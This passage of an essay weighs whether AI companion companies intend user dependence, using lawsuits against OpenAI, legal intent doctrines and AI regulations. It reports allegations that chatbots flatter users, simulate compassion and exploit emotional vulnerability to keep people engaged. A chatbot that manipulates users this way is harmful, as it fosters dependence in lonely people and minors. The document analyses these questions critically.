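Private plaintiffs have made similar allegations. In *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), Lines makes a claim about purpose, alleging that OpenAI "deliberately designed GPT-4o to foster emotional dependence". Jacob Irwin, in his *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), alleges that OpenAI and Altman designed ChatGPT to be addictive, "knowing the product would cause some users to suffer depression and psychosis". In his account, they intended the addiction and foresaw the illness. He also calls his own case the predictable result of "deliberate design choices",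 which readers could easily mistake for a claim that they intended the illness too.

### Claims that need no proof of intent

Florida makes ten claims. The table sets out what it has to show for those most relevant to dependence.

| Claim | What Florida has to show | State of mind required |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair practices | Consumers suffered substantial harm that they could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits did not outweigh | None |
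| Deceptive practices | OpenAI said, did or left out something likely to mislead a reasonable consumer | None |
| Negligence | OpenAI did not take reasonable care, and foreseeable harm followed | None, as carelessness is enough |
| Gross negligence | OpenAI consciously disregarded a serious danger | Awareness of the danger |
| Defective design | ChatGPT was less safe than ordinary consumers expect, or its risks outweighed its benefits | None |
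| Fraudulent misrepresentation | OpenAI made false statements about safety, and people relied on them | Normally, knowledge that the statements were false and an intention that people rely on them |

Florida could win on any of these claims without proving that OpenAI wanted users to become dependent. Even in the fraud claim, the relevant intention is that people believe what OpenAI told them about safety. OpenAI could lose that claim if it lied about safety to attract customers, even if it never considered whether users would become attached.

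The word "willful" can also mislead. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each willful violation of its consumer protection law, which counts a violation as willful if the company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. A company that should have noticed the problem but didn't could therefore violate the law willfully, although no philosopher in this debate would say that it intended the harm.

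The test for unfair practices weighs harm to consumers against benefits, much like the proportionality condition in the principle of double effect. Florida also argues that OpenAI could have used safer designs, much as double effect requires an agent to look for less harmful alternatives. But unlike double effect, the test is the same whether the harm was a means or a side effect.

The case has not yet reached these questions. In September 2026, a federal judge sent it back to state court, deciding only which court should hear the case (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Later that month, Florida asked for an order barring OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without guardrails set by third parties, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

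OpenAI's state of mind could matter more in a criminal case. The Florida Attorney General has announced a criminal investigation of the company, which began after prosecutors read the ChatGPT conversations of a man who shot people at Florida State University. However, the investigation arose from the shooting rather than from a user's attachment to ChatGPT.

### The eight suits of October 2026

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states allege the company designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it for longer. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. The states mention flattery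 and imitated emotion as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent.

The eight states' suits against OpenAI are little stronger as evidence of its intentions than a single suit would be, because, as Bernard and Hendrix point out, the states share the same lawyers and long passages in the complaints are identical. The attorneys general also describe OpenAI's state of mind in different ways. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) summarizes the charge as a "reckless pursuit of profit", which is compatible with indifference to dependence. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused ChatGPT of pretending to be people's "fake friend", which describes the chatbot's behaviour but leaves the company's purpose open.

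OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, that no system can be perfect, and that it would keep working with experts and the states. This is a better answer to the charge that OpenAI did too little to protect users than to the charge that it wanted them to depend on ChatGPT. Break reminders are some evidence against a plan to keep people talking, if OpenAI expects users to take the breaks.

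OpenAI also has defences that don't depend on what it intended. In three private suits over the Florida State University shooting, it argues that ChatGPT isn't a product and so can't be a defective one, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. If courts accept this, Florida's defective-design claim would probably fail too, even if internal messages showed that OpenAI meant to make people dependent. In one of the same suits, a widow argues that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment as a defence, Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports.

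### How lawyers find intent in a company

Courts use legal intent to decide which agreements count, whom to blame and who should bear a risk. Gervais and Nay argue that it has never been simply a description of someone's state of mind. In a well-known American case, a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court held him to the agreement because his words and conduct would have seemed serious to a reasonable buyer.

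Courts may attribute an employee's state of mind to the company, or add together what several employees knew. In the earlier example, one team learned that attached users gave higher ratings, while the executives saw only a chart of those ratings. Philosophers disagree about whether such a company can know or intend anything as a group, but a court could hold that it knew about the attachment. Purpose would be harder to show this way, because adding together what several people knew doesn't create an aim that none of them had.

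Prosecutors can also use deliberate ignorance as a substitute for knowledge. Under the Model Penal Code, a person counts as knowing a fact if he was aware of a high probability that it was true, unless he actually believed that it wasn't. Gervais and Nay suggest that courts may infer such awareness when a company declines to test an opaque system in a high-risk setting. That inference seems fair only if staff suspected a problem.

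Their strongest claim is about engagement. If a company programs a chatbot to maximize retention and the chatbot does so by exploiting emotional vulnerability, they write, the harm is "the successful execution of the design goal". This is a persuasive reason to make the company pay, but it doesn't show what the company intended, because the company may have expected better answers to bring people back.

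Gervais and Nay also list five factors that courts should consider before treating an AI system's behaviour as intentional:

- how far the system acts on its own initiative
- whether it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles
- whether its design leads people to rely on it
- how hard its behaviour is to explain
- whether it operates in a risky setting or among vulnerable people

Under this proposal, courts would use these factors to hold people and companies responsible, not the AI system. The last two factors, obscure workings and use by children, are reasons to make it easier for injured people to win, since those people can't inspect the system and may be unable to protect themselves. The two factors have little to do with anyone's aims, because neither makes a chatbot more likely to have a manipulative designer.

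Gervais and Nay apply their approach to *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a case about a fourteen-year-old boy who killed himself after forming an intense bond with a chatbot. The court refused to dismiss the case. When deciding whether to dismiss, a judge normally assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim. The ruling therefore shows that dependence by design can be the basis of a lawsuit. It does not establish that Character.AI intended dependence, although Gervais and Nay sometimes describe it as a finding that the company had designed the chatbot to make minors dependent.

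### Objectives, effects and design goals

Legislators can write a rule about a company's aims, its product's effects, or particular features, and the choice matters for a company like Birch.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective *or the effect* of materially distorting people's behaviour. The technique must impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A company can therefore breach the ban without aiming to distort anyone's behaviour. It might still dispute whether its technique was purposefully manipulative, especially if the chatbot learned the technique in training.

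The same article also prohibits systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, and the ban again covers both objective and effect. It may not protect a lonely man with a good job and no disability. Ordinary attachment could fall outside both bans, because a person can grow fond of a chatbot without making a harmful decision. The Act mostly leaves compensation to other laws, as Gervais and Nay observe, and the European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal on liability for AI.

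China's internet regulator addressed the moral question more directly in draft rules on human-like AI services, published in December 2025. The draft prohibits providers from making it a design goal to replace social interaction, control users' psychology, or induce addiction and dependence. This ban would apply to Alder but not to Birch, because dependence was never Birch's goal. Birch would still have duties, however, because the draft also requires providers to assess users' dependence and intervene when they find addiction.

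The main American laws on companion chatbots mostly regulate the chatbots' features. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. Every three hours, companies must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. New York requires a similar procedure and regular reminders that the companion isn't human. Utah's more general law, which Gervais and Nay describe, requires disclosure in some interactions where a consumer might mistake an AI for a person.

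Alder could comply with these American rules as easily as Birch and still build its business on users' dependence. But a rule about features is simpler to enforce, because an inspector can check whether a reminder appears without reading anyone's emails.

### Using the law in a moral judgment

Intention can matter morally even though Florida doesn't have to prove it. A driver who carelessly breaks someone's leg owes the same medical bills as one who does it on purpose, but nobody infers that the two acted equally badly. Legislators who want consumers to get compensation have practical reasons not to require proof of intention, since it is expensive to prove and easy to hide.

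Lawyers also distinguish in some places between intending a result and foreseeing it. Under the Model Penal Code, a shopkeeper who sells a crowbar to help a burglary is an accomplice, while one who merely knows the buyer will use it for a burglary normally isn't. Defenders of double effect can cite such rules as signs that many people see a moral difference between the two. The rules can also be explained practically, since shopkeepers could hardly trade if they had to answer for everything they knew about their customers.

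A verdict against OpenAI for deceptive practices would show that it misled people, but not that it intended users to become dependent. OpenAI could win because ChatGPT isn't legally a product, or because Florida couldn't prove what caused a particular harm. Neither result would show that OpenAI didn't want people to depend on ChatGPT.

The evidence from these cases may be more useful than the verdicts. Plaintiffs can demand internal documents and question executives under oath, which few outside researchers can do. If the parties settle, plaintiffs may never do so in open court. Meta had agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims over children's safety before the eight states sued OpenAI, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026).
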